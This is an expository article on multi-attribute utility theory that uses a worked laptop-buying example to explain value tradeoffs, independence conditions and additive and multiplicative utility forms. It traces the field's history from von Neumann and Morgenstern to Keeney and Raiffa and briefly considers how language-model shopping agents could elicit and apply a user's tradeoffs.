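# Value tradeoffs in multi-attribute utility theory and their use by language-model agents

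## Attributes, options and what a value tradeoff is

Multi-attribute utility theory is a method for choosing among options that differ in several respects when no option is best in all of them. It belongs to decision analysis, a field that breaks hard choices into parts that people can think about one at a time. The standard account is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976, reissued by Cambridge University Press in 1993). Analysts first used such methods on large public and industrial problems. *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977) collects studies of where to build nuclear power stations in the Pacific Northwest, which paths two spacecraft should take to Jupiter and Saturn, and how to fight a forest pest in New Brunswick. A person choosing a laptop faces the same kind of problem on a smaller scale.

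Suppose a buyer has narrowed the search to three machines.

| Laptop | Price | Battery life | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $780 | 8 hours | 1.96 kg |
| B | $1,100 | 14 hours | 1.6 kg |
| C | $1,420 | 12 hours | 1.06 kg |

("Mass" is the safer word for the last column, because decision analysts use "weight" for a number that expresses how much an improvement matters.)

The buyer wants to spend less, work longer away from a socket, and carry less weight. Each of these is an objective, which is something the buyer is trying to achieve, with a direction such as less or more. An attribute is a measurable feature that the buyer can use to compare options on an objective. Here the attributes are price in dollars, battery life in hours and mass in kilograms. An option is one of the things the buyer could choose. The analysis treats each option as a list of its attribute levels, so laptop B is the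 triple ($1,100, 14 hours, 1.6 kg). *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969) describes options in the same way, as strings of numbers in which each number is the score on one attribute.

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting attributes to measure the achievement of objectives*, say that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The battery life printed on a laptop's box may not be direct if the manufacturer measured it with the screen dimmed, because the buyer cares about hours of actual work. Choosing a measure can also involve a value judgment that nobody notices. An online summary of Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* includes his example of a program to reduce deaths. Counting fatalities gives equal weight to the deaths of a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old, while counting expected years of life lost (66 and 6)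 makes saving the child eleven times as important. A laptop buyer makes a similar but smaller choice when deciding whether "price" means the price today or the cost per year of use.

### Why the buyer cannot avoid a tradeoff

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Suppose a fourth laptop costs $1,200, has 12 hours of battery life and weighs 1.7 kg. B is cheaper, runs longer and is lighter, so the buyer can rule out the fourth laptop however much they care about battery life, as long as they prefer more of it to less.

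Dominance doesn't rule out A, B or C, because A is the cheapest, B runs the longest and C is the lightest. Keeney and Raiffa, in the chapter *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, point out that this is usually the case in complex decisions, where checking for dominance may remove a few options but often leaves no single winner. Somebody then has to decide whether the gains from choosing one machine over another are worth the losses. Going from A to B costs $320, adds six hours of running time and saves 0.36 kg. Going from B to C costs another $320, loses two hours and saves 0.54 kg.

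One apparent shortcut is to filter the options, but choosing cutoffs still implies value tradeoffs. A buyer who insists on at least 10 hours of battery life and a price under $1,200 is left with B without explicitly weighing one attribute against another. But a firm $1,200 limit means the buyer would reject a machine at $1,201 no matter how light it was or how long it ran, which few people would endorse if asked. *Making Better Decision Makers* (Keeney, 2004) lists optimizing one objective subject to constraints on the others among the ways that decision tools oversimplify a problem.

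Another shortcut is to imagine an ideal laptop with the best level of everything ($780, 14 hours, 1.06 kg) and buy whichever real one comes closest. A falls short of the ideal by 6 hours and 0.90 kg, B by $320 and 0.54 kg, and C by $640 and 2 hours. To decide which is closest, the buyer has to add hours, kilograms and dollars together. Bell and colleagues find this procedure mathematically satisfying but unusable until someone has decided how much each kind of shortfall should count.

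One way to put the shortfalls in common units is to divide each by the full spread between the best and worst laptop on that attribute. The totals are then 2.0 for A, 1.1 for B and about 1.3 for C, so B wins. But this method treats $640, 6 hours and 0.90 kg as equally important, which values an hour of battery life at about $107 without asking the buyer. If the shop adds a $2,060 laptop and the other two spreads stay the same, the price spread doubles and so does the implied dollar value of an hour of battery life, even though the buyer's tastes haven't changed.

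### Indifference and named amounts

We can find a buyer's value tradeoffs by asking which options the buyer is indifferent between. A person is indifferent between two options when they consider neither better than the other. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the example of a new doctor weighing job offers. She would be just as happy with $100,000 a year in Los Angeles as with $120,000 in Ann Arbor, taking the cost of living into account and assuming the posts are equally prestigious. Living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is therefore worth $20,000 a year to her, at least at those salaries.

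A value tradeoff is how much of one attribute a person would give up for a stated gain in another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. In both definitions, the gain exactly offsets the loss, so the person is indifferent between accepting both and accepting neither. When the attribute given up is money, the amount is the person's willingness to pay, which is the price increase that exactly cancels the gain.

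A student who works all day in libraries where the sockets are always occupied might be indifferent between laptop A and a hypothetical version of A that costs $300 more and runs for 14 hours instead of eight. Her tradeoff is $300 for six more hours of battery life. The hypothetical version costs $1,080 and still has a mass of 1.96 kg. Laptop B has the same battery life as this version, costs $20 more and is 0.36 kg lighter. If she would pay more than $20 to carry 0.36 kg less, she prefers B to the hypothetical version, and since she values that version the same as A, she should prefer B to A. Another buyer, who always works at a desk, might know the same facts about the same three laptops but be willing to pay only $30 for the six hours. For him the hypothetical version costs $810, so he should choose B over A only if losing 0.36 kg is worth more than $290 to him.

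The student never had to say how important batteries are. Buyers readily say that price matters more than battery life, but this is not yet a tradeoff, because it is compatible with almost any choice. A buyer who says it may still pay an extra $5 for six more hours of battery life and refuse to pay $640 for ten more minutes. Someone willing to pay $300 for the six hours could say it sincerely, and so could someone willing to pay $30. The statement starts to rule out choices only when it specifies how many dollars the buyer would pay for how many hours.

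Keeney has argued for decades that ranking the importance of objectives without knowing their ranges (how far apart the best and worst options are on each) violates decision analysis. According to the summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, it is meaningless to call minimizing casualties five times as important as minimizing costs, but meaningful to call one fewer casualty as desirable as saving five million dollars. An analyst could use only the second statement, though people may find it more uncomfortable.

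Even a tradeoff that specifies amounts holds only from a particular starting point. The student's two hours between 8 and 10 might be worth much more to her than the two between 14 and 16, when the library has closed. Smith and Dyer note that their doctor might well pay more to live in San Francisco if her salary were higher. A full account of someone's preferences could therefore need a separate tradeoff for every starting point, which would be too many to ask about. Much of the theory's mathematics concerns when a few answers are enough, particularly when a person's tradeoffs fit a simple formula that adds up a score for each attribute.

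### Sure things and gambles

The laptop figures are certain enough to treat as known, so the buyer knows what each option will deliver and only has to work out which is better. Decision analysts call this choice under certainty. In choice under risk, the buyer knows only the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a refurbished laptop's battery might be equally likely to run for 14 hours or 6.

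When each option's outcome is certain, a value function is enough to represent a person's preferences. It gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options between which the person is indifferent. Only the order of the numbers matters, so, as Smith and Dyer note, any transformation that preserves the order represents the same preferences. If two laptops differ only in battery life, the number of hours can serve as the value function.

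A value function only has to rank certain outcomes, while a utility function must also rank gambles. The usual rule for choosing between gambles, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory in the 1940s, is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose 6 hours has a utility of 0, 14 hours has a utility of 1, and the buyer is indifferent between a certain 9 hours and a gamble with a 60% chance of 14 hours and a 40% chance of 6. Then 9 hours has a utility of 0.6. The refurbished machine has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the buyer should take the certain 9 hours, even though the refurbished battery averages 10. Ranking the options by average hours would have favored the refurbished machine, so hours can serve as this buyer's value function but not as a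 utility function.

Keeney describes judging value tradeoffs and judging risk tolerance as separate skills. Value tradeoffs compare amounts on different objectives, such as dollars and hours, while risk tolerance concerns different amounts on the same objective, such as 6, 9 and 14 hours. Buying a laptop mostly requires value tradeoffs, though risk tolerance matters when the battery life is uncertain or the laptop might break down. The whole subject is nonetheless called "utility theory".

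### A book for the confused decision maker

Howard Raiffa (1924–2016) came to the subject from statistics and game theory, and partly from a problem of his own. In 1957 he was at Columbia and had an offer from Harvard. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that neither place dominated the other, so he and his wife ran what he calls a primitive analysis with 10 objectives, and Harvard won easily. (There is a well-known story that a colleague teased him for struggling, given that he was supposed to be an expert on decisions, and that he protested that this one was for real. Raiffa says he never said it.)

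Howard Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, reviewing the methods behind its reports. He often found too little attention to competing objectives, and thought that quantifiable considerations were crowding out softer ones. In response, he wrote the paper on multi-attributed alternatives, which RAND published in 1969 after earlier versions had circulated. He then developed the ideas with Ralph Keeney, whom he describes as his doctoral student and credits with most of what followed.

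According to the publisher's description, Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book is about a confused decision maker who wants to make a reasonable and responsible choice and needs a systematic way to probe his true feelings. In the opening chapter, *The Problem*, Keeney and Raiffa concentrate on preferences and set aside the estimation of probabilities, which they thought other scholars had covered well. They quote an associate's view that the purpose of analysis is "to get your head straightened out!" This assumes that the decision maker really is confused, in that people have feelings about money, time and convenience but may not have worked out what those feelings imply when they conflict.

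In their *Preface to First Edition*, Keeney and Raiffa call their approach prescriptive, meaning that it offers advice to "normally intelligent people" who want to think hard about a real problem. They say it is not descriptive, or an account of how people actually choose, because most people don't try to think systematically about hard choices. They also don't call it normative, a word they reserve for theories about superrational beings. Bell and colleagues observe that economists had mostly used utility functions to describe the behavior of idealized consumers and seldom to help an actual person decide.

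Shoppers often choose the first decent laptop on the page, but that is no objection to the theory. Keeney and Raiffa thought people could use help more or less because they choose this way. A better objection is that the advice can only be as good as the buyer's answers. If a buyer has no settled view about what six hours of battery life are worth, or gives a different figure depending on how the analyst asks, careful arithmetic will not fix the problem.

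Keeney once sketched how much thought people give to 10,000 typical decisions, from choosing shoes to storing nuclear waste. He guessed that 1,000 deserve careful thought, but only 40 get systematic thought and 2 are resolved using explicit tradeoffs. He thought 20 should be resolved that way. These figures are not data, but the gap he describes seems plausible, since people rarely do a formal analysis for everyday purchases.

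A language-model agent, meaning a language model that takes actions such as searching or buying for a user, could make that kind of help cheap enough to use when buying a laptop. The agent would have to ask questions that get the buyer to state amounts, not just say that price matters. It would have to infer tradeoffs the buyer never stated, perhaps from an earlier purchase of something light and expensive. It would also have to apply these tradeoffs, so that if a buyer values an hour of battery life at $50, the agent's choice reflects that value however attractively a seller describes another laptop.

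An agent would often have to choose with little instruction. If the user says only "get me a good laptop for under $1,500", then A, B and C all qualify, and the agent has to use a default tradeoff, the one it makes when the user has stated none. An agent that buys C instead of B spends $320 more of the user's money and gives up two hours of battery life to save 0.54 kg, whether or not anyone intended that tradeoff.

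## When tradeoffs can be written as one formula, 1944 to 1976

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. In the 1947 edition they proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One condition, which decision theorists now call independence, is that preferences between prizes carry over to gambles. Someone who prefers laptop B to laptop A should also prefer a 50% chance of B to a 50% chance of A, if both gambles otherwise pay nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated this condition. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *Independence Condition for Preferences*, describe the great confusion that followed until Edmond Malinvaud pointed out in 1952 that the original setup already contained it. Later authors also used "independence" for several different conditions about attributes.

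The theorem applies to laptops as well as to money. An analyst can score a whole laptop in the same way as the 9-hour battery, by asking the buyer what chance of getting the best combination of price, battery life and mass, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as getting that laptop for certain. But with ten levels of each attribute there are 1,000 possible laptops, so the buyer has to answer 998 questions after the analyst has fixed the scores of the best and worst. If the buyer's utility is a sum of separate scores for price, battery life and mass, 26 numbers are enough: eight intermediate scores for each attribute, and two weights (the third follows because the weights add up to 1). Economists, psychologists and operations researchers took about three decades to work out when such a sum is valid.

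### Adding up scores for certain outcomes

A value function, which ranks options whose outcomes are certain, is additive if it has the form

v(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ).

Here x is an option with n attributes and xᵢ is its level on attribute i. The component value function vᵢ converts that level into a score from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best). The weight wᵢ is the value of moving attribute i from its worst level to its best, relative to the same move on the other attributes.

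The student who works in libraries would pay $300 to go from 8 to 14 hours of battery life. Suppose she would also pay $340 to go from 1.96 kg to 1.06 kg. Going from the highest price to the lowest saves her $640. Together the three improvements are worth $1,280 to her, so the weights are 0.50 for price, 0.23 for battery life and 0.27 for mass. Suppose too that every dollar matters equally to her, and so does every gram, but the early hours of battery life matter more than the later ones, so 12 hours scores 0.8.

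| Laptop | Price (weight 0.50) | Battery life (0.23) | Mass (0.27) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 |

She should buy B. It costs $320 more than A, but the extra battery life is worth $300 to her and the lower weight is worth $136, so she gains $116.

This arithmetic values the six extra hours at $300 on every laptop, whether it weighs 1.06 kg or 1.96 kg. It therefore suits only a buyer whose tradeoff between price and battery life does not depend on weight. This condition is called preferential independence. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines a pair of attributes as preferentially independent of the others if a person's preferences among levels of the pair do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Price and battery life are preferentially independent of mass if the student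 would make the same choices between price-and-battery combinations among heavy laptops as among light ones. Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest.

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005) set out the central theorem in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (MCDM stands for multiple criteria decision making). If at least three attributes matter to a person who can compare any two options and has transitive preferences (preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C), then an additive value function requires only mutual preferential independence and two technical conditions.

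With only two attributes, preferential independence is a weak condition. A buyer meets it if they prefer more battery life at every price and a lower price at every battery life. This doesn't guarantee an additive formula, so the two-attribute theorem needs a further condition.

Some purchases don't meet even the less demanding version of the condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a meal with two attributes, main course and wine. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no single score for red wine works for both meals. A laptop buyer can violate the three-attribute condition less obviously. A commuter who would leave a heavy laptop at home most days might pay $350 for six more hours of battery life on a 1.06 kg machine but only $200 for the same six hours on a 1.96 kg one. He always prefers longer battery life, but the amount he would pay for it depends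 on the laptop's mass.

### Why the conditions are enough

Bouyssou and Pirlot explain the theorem by analogy with measuring length. To measure a stick, we can lay copies of a standard rod end to end and count them. Piling up goods doesn't work in the same way for preferences. They describe a shopper who prefers three pairs of pants and no jacket to three jackets and no pants. If value simply accumulated with the pile, adding three pairs of pants to each side would leave her preference unchanged, and she would prefer six pairs of pants to three pairs and three jackets. A fairly rational person might well not. (An additive value function can accommodate this shopper, as long as the second three pairs of pants are worth less to her than the first three.)

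Conjoint measurement avoids the problem by using a fixed improvement on one attribute as the unit for measuring another. For a laptop that runs for 8 hours, the unit could be a price cut from $1,080 to $980.

1. Ask the student what battery life at $1,080 would be as good as 8 hours at $980. Suppose she says 9 hours. The step from 8 to 9 hours is then worth one rod.
2. Ask what battery life at $1,080 would be as good as 9 hours at $980, and then as good as 11 hours at $980. If she answers 11 and 14, the steps from 9 to 11 and from 11 to 14 are also worth one rod each. The levels 8, 9, 11 and 14 hours get scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.
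3. Now use the step from 8 to 9 hours to measure price. Ask what price for an 8-hour laptop would be as good as 9 hours at $980, and then as good as 9 hours at $880. If she says $880 and $780, the prices $1,080, $980, $880 and $780 also get scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

If the scores can be added, laptops with the same total should be equally good. Four laptops have a total of 3: $1,080 with 14 hours, $980 with 11, $880 with 9 and $780 with 8. The student's answers show that the $1,080 and $980 laptops are equally good, and that the $880 and $780 laptops are too, but they don't show whether the first pair is as good as the second.

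The extra condition for two attributes, which mathematicians call the Thomsen condition, supplies the connection. Decision analysts use a version called corresponding tradeoffs. The cut from $980 to $880 matches the step from 8 to 9 hours, which matches the cut from $1,080 to $980, which matches the step from 9 to 11 hours. The condition requires the first and last of these changes to match, so cutting the price from $980 to $880 is worth as much as going from 9 to 11 hours. Then $880 with 9 hours is as good as $980 with 11, and all four laptops are tied. The student is therefore indifferent between 8 hours at $780 and 14 hours at $1,080, which is her original $300 tradeoff.

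With a third attribute, preferential independence is enough, and the student doesn't need to accept a separate condition. Suppose that reducing the mass from 1.96 kg to 1.70 kg is also worth one rod. At 8 hours, cutting the price from $980 to $880 is then worth as much as this reduction in mass. If tradeoffs between price and mass don't depend on battery life, the same is true at 9 hours, so a 1.96 kg laptop at $880 with 9 hours is as good as a 1.70 kg laptop at $980 with 9 hours. Similarly, at $1,080, going from 9 to 11 hours is worth as much as the reduction in mass. If tradeoffs between battery life and mass don't depend on price, the same is true at $980, so a 1.96 kg laptop at $980 with 11 hours is also as good as the 1.70 kg laptop. The two heavier laptops are therefore as good as each other, which is the missing link.

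The rest of the argument repeats these steps with smaller and smaller price cuts until the scores cover every price and battery life. This requires the technical conditions. Restricted solvability means that if one battery life makes a laptop better than some target and another makes it worse, a battery life in between makes it exactly as good. The Archimedean condition means that enough small steps can cover any difference, however large. Bouyssou and Pirlot show why the word "restricted" matters with the example of a firm choosing investments, which might refuse to enter the cocaine trade for any profit. No amount of money would then make that project as good as an ordinary one, which would violate an unrestricted version of solvability but not the restricted one. Only the zero points and common unit of the resulting scores are arbitrary.

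The economist Gérard Debreu arrived at this theory separately from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, who worked together. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) relied on a geometrical result about three families of parallel straight lines, which G. Thomsen had first proved under stronger assumptions. On a chart with price along one axis and battery life along the other, curves can join the laptops that a buyer finds equally good. The buyer has an additive value function if stretching the two axes can turn all these curves into parallel straight lines. For the student, this stretching spaces 8, 9, 11 and 14 hours evenly.

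Luce and Tukey's 1964 paper gave an algebraic treatment built on sequences of equal steps, and introduced the name "conjoint measurement". Luce and Tukey were interested in measurement in general, because a British scientific committee had concluded in 1940 that psychology could not measure sensations without some equivalent of laying rods end to end. Debreu's approach remained more common, though Wakker generalized Debreu's theorem in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) and argued there that the algebraic approach was preferable.

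A real shop complicates this because it sells a limited number of machines and may have none with exactly 9 hours of battery life. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options, from three levels on each of two attributes, that satisfies independence but fits no additive formula. In four of its comparisons, the preferred options together contain exactly the same attribute levels as the rejected ones. An additive formula would give the two groups the same total score, so the preferred option couldn't have the higher score in all four comparisons. No finite list of conditions rules out this kind of conflict for collections of every size. But a computer can check whether an additive formula fits a particular set of choices, which is probably more useful to a shopper than the theorem.

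### From sums to gambles

A formula that correctly ranks laptops whose attributes are known with certainty may still rank gambles incorrectly. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that taking the exponential of an additive value function turns the sum into a product without changing the order of the options, so under certainty the two formulas represent the same preferences. But expected utility depends on averages, and averaging the sums can favor a different gamble than averaging the products. Keeney and Raiffa write that uncertainty compounds the tradeoff problem.

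Peter Fishburn, of the Research Analysis Corporation, studied when a sum of attribute values also represents preferences between gambles. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products relied on additive values, often implicitly, although nobody had given a satisfactory definition based on gambles. His definition used indifference between certain pairs of gambles. The condition, now usually called additive independence, is that preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each attribute separately, not on which levels occur together.

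Suppose a seller of refurbished laptops charges one price and picks the machine by tossing a coin. In the first offer, the laptop is either best on both battery life and mass (14 hours, 1.06 kg) or worst on both (8 hours, 1.96 kg). In the second, it is best on one and worst on the other (14 hours and 1.96 kg, or 8 hours and 1.06 kg). Both offers give a 50% chance of the long battery life and a 50% chance of the low mass, so a buyer whose preferences are additive independent is indifferent between them.

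The additive formula follows in one step. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, states the two-attribute condition in terms of 50-50 gambles like these. Let x be battery life and y be mass, with worst levels x₀ and y₀. If the buyer is indifferent between the two kinds of gamble for every x and y, their expected utilities are equal:

½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y).

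Setting u(x₀, y₀) to 0 and doubling both sides gives u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), which is a score for battery life plus a score for mass. Fishburn's general result doesn't assume continuity or restrict the attributes, so it works for colors and operating systems as well as hours.

Additive independence is a strong assumption, and Ralph Keeney looked for a weaker one in his doctoral thesis, which Raiffa supervised. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, began with the idea that a person's caution about gambles on one attribute might not depend on the others. He then generalized this to utility independence. Battery life is utility independent of mass if preferences among gambles on battery life alone are the same at every fixed mass. The buyer who was indifferent between a certain 9 hours and a 60% chance of 14 (otherwise 6) would have to remain indifferent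 between them at both 1.06 kg and 1.96 kg. Utility independence does not cover gambles in which both attributes vary.

Preferences among gambles determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit. So if a buyer ranks gambles on battery life the same way at every mass, the utility curve for battery life at one mass must be a stretched and shifted copy of the curve at any other. Keeney's derivation starts by writing this down for each attribute:

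u(x, y) = f(y)u(x, y₀) + g(y)

u(x, y) = h(x)u(x₀, y) + m(x)

Again let u(x₀, y₀) be 0. Putting x = x₀ into the top line gives g(y) = u(x₀, y), and putting y = y₀ into the bottom line gives m(x) = u(x, y₀). Substituting these and setting the two expressions for u(x, y) equal gives

f(y)u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) = h(x)u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀),

which rearranges to

[f(y) − 1] / u(x₀, y) = [h(x) − 1] / u(x, y₀).

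The left side depends only on mass and the right side only on battery life. They can be equal for every laptop only if both are equal to the same constant, k. Then h(x) = 1 + ku(x, y₀), and so

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + ku(x, y₀)u(x₀, y).

To put this on convenient scales, write u(x, y₀) as k₁u₁ and u(x₀, y) as k₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ each run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of a laptop with the best battery life and the worst mass, and k₂ is the utility of one with the best mass and the worst battery life. A laptop that is best on both has a utility of 1, so 1 = k₁ + k₂ + kk₁k₂. This fixes the last coefficient:

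u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The analyst needs only two single-attribute utility functions and the constants k₁ and k₂, which come from questions about the two mixed laptops.

Multiplying the formula by k and adding 1 turns it into a product, 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂). The same pattern extends to any number of attributes:

1 + ku = Π(1 + kkᵢuᵢ),

where Π means that we multiply the terms for all the attributes together. Setting every attribute to its best level gives 1 + k = Π(1 + kkᵢ), which determines k. If the kᵢ add up to 1, then k is 0 and the formula reduces to the additive one, u = Σ kᵢuᵢ. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive, and if they add up to more than 1, k is between −1 and 0.

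For three or more attributes, Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions that force utility to be either additive or multiplicative, with exactly as many assumptions as attributes. A laptop buyer would have to accept three:

- tradeoffs between battery life and price do not depend on mass
- tradeoffs between battery life and mass do not depend on price
- preferences among gambles on battery life do not depend on price or mass.

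Checking the assumptions never requires people to think about more than two attributes at once, so Keeney thought it reasonable to expect them to judge whether the assumptions suit their problem. He sketched a six-attribute application to the development of Mexico City's airports.

These assumptions leave only two possible formulas. The tradeoff assumptions imply that an additive value function exists, so we can describe each laptop by its total value. Making every laptop in a gamble on battery life cheaper by the same amount adds the same value to each outcome. By the assumption about gambles, this price cut doesn't change the certain battery life that the buyer finds as good as the gamble, so the total value of the laptop with that battery life rises by the same amount too. The buyer's attitude to risk therefore doesn't change as total value rises. This means the utility function must be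 either a straight line, which keeps the sum, or an exponential, which turns it into a product.

### What a coin toss reveals about complements

Return to the commuter, and hold the price fixed. Suppose he gives a utility of 0.4 to the 14-hour laptop that weighs 1.96 kg, and 0.3 to the 8-hour laptop that weighs 1.06 kg. To find k, we solve

1 + k = (1 + 0.4k)(1 + 0.3k) = 1 + 0.7k + 0.12k².

This gives 0.3k = 0.12k², so k = 2.5. The other solution, k = 0, applies only when the constants add up to 1. With k = 2.5, the seller's two offers have different expected utilities.

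| Offer, with a 50% chance of each laptop | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Best on both (14 hours, 1.06 kg) or worst on both (8 hours, 1.96 kg) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 |
| Best on one only (14 hours, 1.96 kg, or 8 hours, 1.06 kg) | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 |

The commuter would rather gamble on getting both improvements, at the risk of a heavy laptop with a short battery life, than be sure of getting only one. Battery life and low mass are complements for him, meaning that each is worth more when he also has the other. Separately they are worth 0.4 and 0.3, but together they are worth 1. The extra 0.3 comes from the combination, presumably because he would regularly take a laptop on the train only if it were light and lasted all day.

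An additive utility function can't represent this preference, whatever its weights. The two weights must add up to 1, and each offer includes each improvement with a probability of one half, so both offers have an expected utility of 0.5. Asking the commuter more carefully how much he cares about battery life wouldn't help, because his preference depends on how the two improvements combine, and an additive function has no term for that.

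Attributes can also be substitutes. Another buyer might care about battery life and fast charging, either of which gets her through the day. If one improvement alone has a utility of 0.8 and the other 0.7, the coefficient on the combination is −0.5 and k is about −0.9. She would take the offer that guarantees her one of the improvements, which has an expected utility of 0.75, over the all-or-nothing offer, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

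When the price is fixed, an additive value function can still correctly rank laptops whose specifications the commuter knows for certain. Taking logarithms of 1 + ku turns the product into a sum, with weights of about 0.55 for battery life and 0.45 for mass, and with suitably curved component value functions. This sum ranks every combination of battery life and mass in the same order as his utility function does. It fails only if someone averages it to evaluate a gamble, in which case it would rate both of the seller's offers at 0.5.

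### When attributes interact

Price usually matters too, and once it is included, neither formula fits the commuter's preferences. He would pay $350 for six more hours of battery life on the light laptop but $200 on the heavy one, so his tradeoff between price and battery life depends on mass. The multiplicative formula allows for interactions, so it can represent his attitude to gambles on combinations of attributes. But a multiplicative utility function becomes additive when we take logarithms, so it requires the same preferential independence that he violates and cannot represent his varying willingness to pay.

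Bouyssou and Pirlot describe independence as an almost universally accepted hypothesis in their field, but stress that it is easy to find cases where it is inadequate. Besides the gourmet, they mention a diner who prefers pizza to steak but also likes variety. If this diner eats pizza today, they would rather have steak tomorrow, and if they eat steak today, they would rather have pizza tomorrow, so their preference for tomorrow depends on what they eat today.

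Many authors reply that such failures almost always come from choosing the attributes badly. If the diner cares about variety, variety should be an attribute. If the commuter replaced battery life and mass with "hours of work away from the desk each week", his price tradeoffs might be quite regular. This is often good advice, but battery life and mass are printed on the box, whereas somebody would have to estimate the hours of work from the commuter's habits. The claim is also hard to test, because an analyst who is free to redefine the attributes can nearly always find a description that removes the interaction. "Almost always" is therefore more a judgment by practitioners than a finding, though this matters less for a method of giving advice than it would for a theory of how people behave.

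Another option is to keep both attributes and group them. Keeney's 1971 derivation also works when x or y is a bundle of several attributes. The commuter's utility could have one part for price and another for portability, with the two-attribute formula used to calculate portability from battery life and mass. Suppose the two parts add together, every dollar matters equally, and going from worst to best on both battery life and mass is worth $500 to him. With the same constants as before, six more hours are worth 0.4 × $500 = $200 on the heavy laptop and (0.4 + 0.3) × $500 = $350 on the light one. These match the amounts he would pay, and the formula needed only one extra term.

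More general formulas let every attribute interact with every other, but they require more questions. In an early case described in Keeney's 1975 survey, Yntema and Klem studied the safety of landing an aircraft by asking twenty US Air Force pilots about combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Their formula, known as the multilinear form, used three single-attribute utility functions and eight scaling constants, one for each combination of best and worst levels. Each pilot then chose between the situations in forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged the agreement with the formula satisfactory. Eight constants are manageable, but the number doubles with each added attribute, reaching 1,024 for ten attributes, whereas the multiplicative form would need only ten. Keeney therefore considered only the additive and multiplicative forms practical for problems with about four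 or more attributes.

Unlike the additive form, the multiplicative form can also reverse preferences over an attribute. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975) proves that this must happen for some attribute if utility is unbounded both above and below and the additive form doesn't hold. In the commuter's formula, the battery-life factor is 1 + u₁, because k × k₁ = 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. If a battery were so bad that u₁ fell below −1, this factor would be negative, and a lighter laptop would get a lower utility than a heavier one. An analyst can avoid this by keeping to the range of levels used to set the scales.

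Keeney also defended using the simple forms when their assumptions aren't exactly true. Keeney (1971), *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, discusses them as approximations, and the 1975 survey suggests fitting different formulas to separate regions if one won't do. Keeney could also cite cases where the assumptions held. For his thesis he interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about running short of blood and letting it expire, and found that her preferences satisfied utility independence. J. G. Roche found preferential independence for every pair of attributes among nine school officials weighing the budgets of four teaching programs. These were small studies of people who were professionally responsible for the decision and had time to think about it. They offer some support for the assumptions in carefully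 prepared problems, but they don't show how often a laptop buyer's preferences would satisfy them.

By the time Keeney and Raiffa's book appeared in 1976, an analyst could choose between the additive and multiplicative forms after checking a few conditions with the decision maker. Both forms require one utility function and one scaling constant for each attribute. In 1975, Keeney wrote that quantifying the decision maker's preferences was still the weakest part of applying decision analysis to problems with several objectives.

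## How analysts interview a decision maker, 1970s to 1990s

Analysts usually quantified a decision maker's preferences in an interview. Keeney thought that organizations put too little effort into this. They might spend several man-years modelling what each option would do, then give the results to a decision maker who had perhaps a week to think about them. Keeney suggested that moving a few man-months from modelling to quantifying preferences would sometimes be worthwhile.

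Analysts still follow much the same order. In the British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, they list the options, check for dominance, construct component value functions, assign weights, calculate overall value and run a sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see whether the answer changes). When a project needs less rigor, they can skip the value functions and rate each option directly.

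### Objectives, attributes and ranges

The analyst starts by asking what the decision maker wants to achieve. The answers tend to mix broad aims with narrow ones, so analysts often arrange them in a hierarchy. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, did this with members of Woodward-Clyde, a consulting firm, and ended up with ten attributes covering such things as retained earnings, salaries and the retirement plan. The firm had no particular decision to make, but Keeney thought the exercise was still useful for finding out where people disagreed.

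Each objective then needs an attribute. Bell and colleagues say attributes should not overlap, but this rule is easy to break. For example, a buyer who lists both "battery life" and "hours away from a socket" will count the same hours twice.

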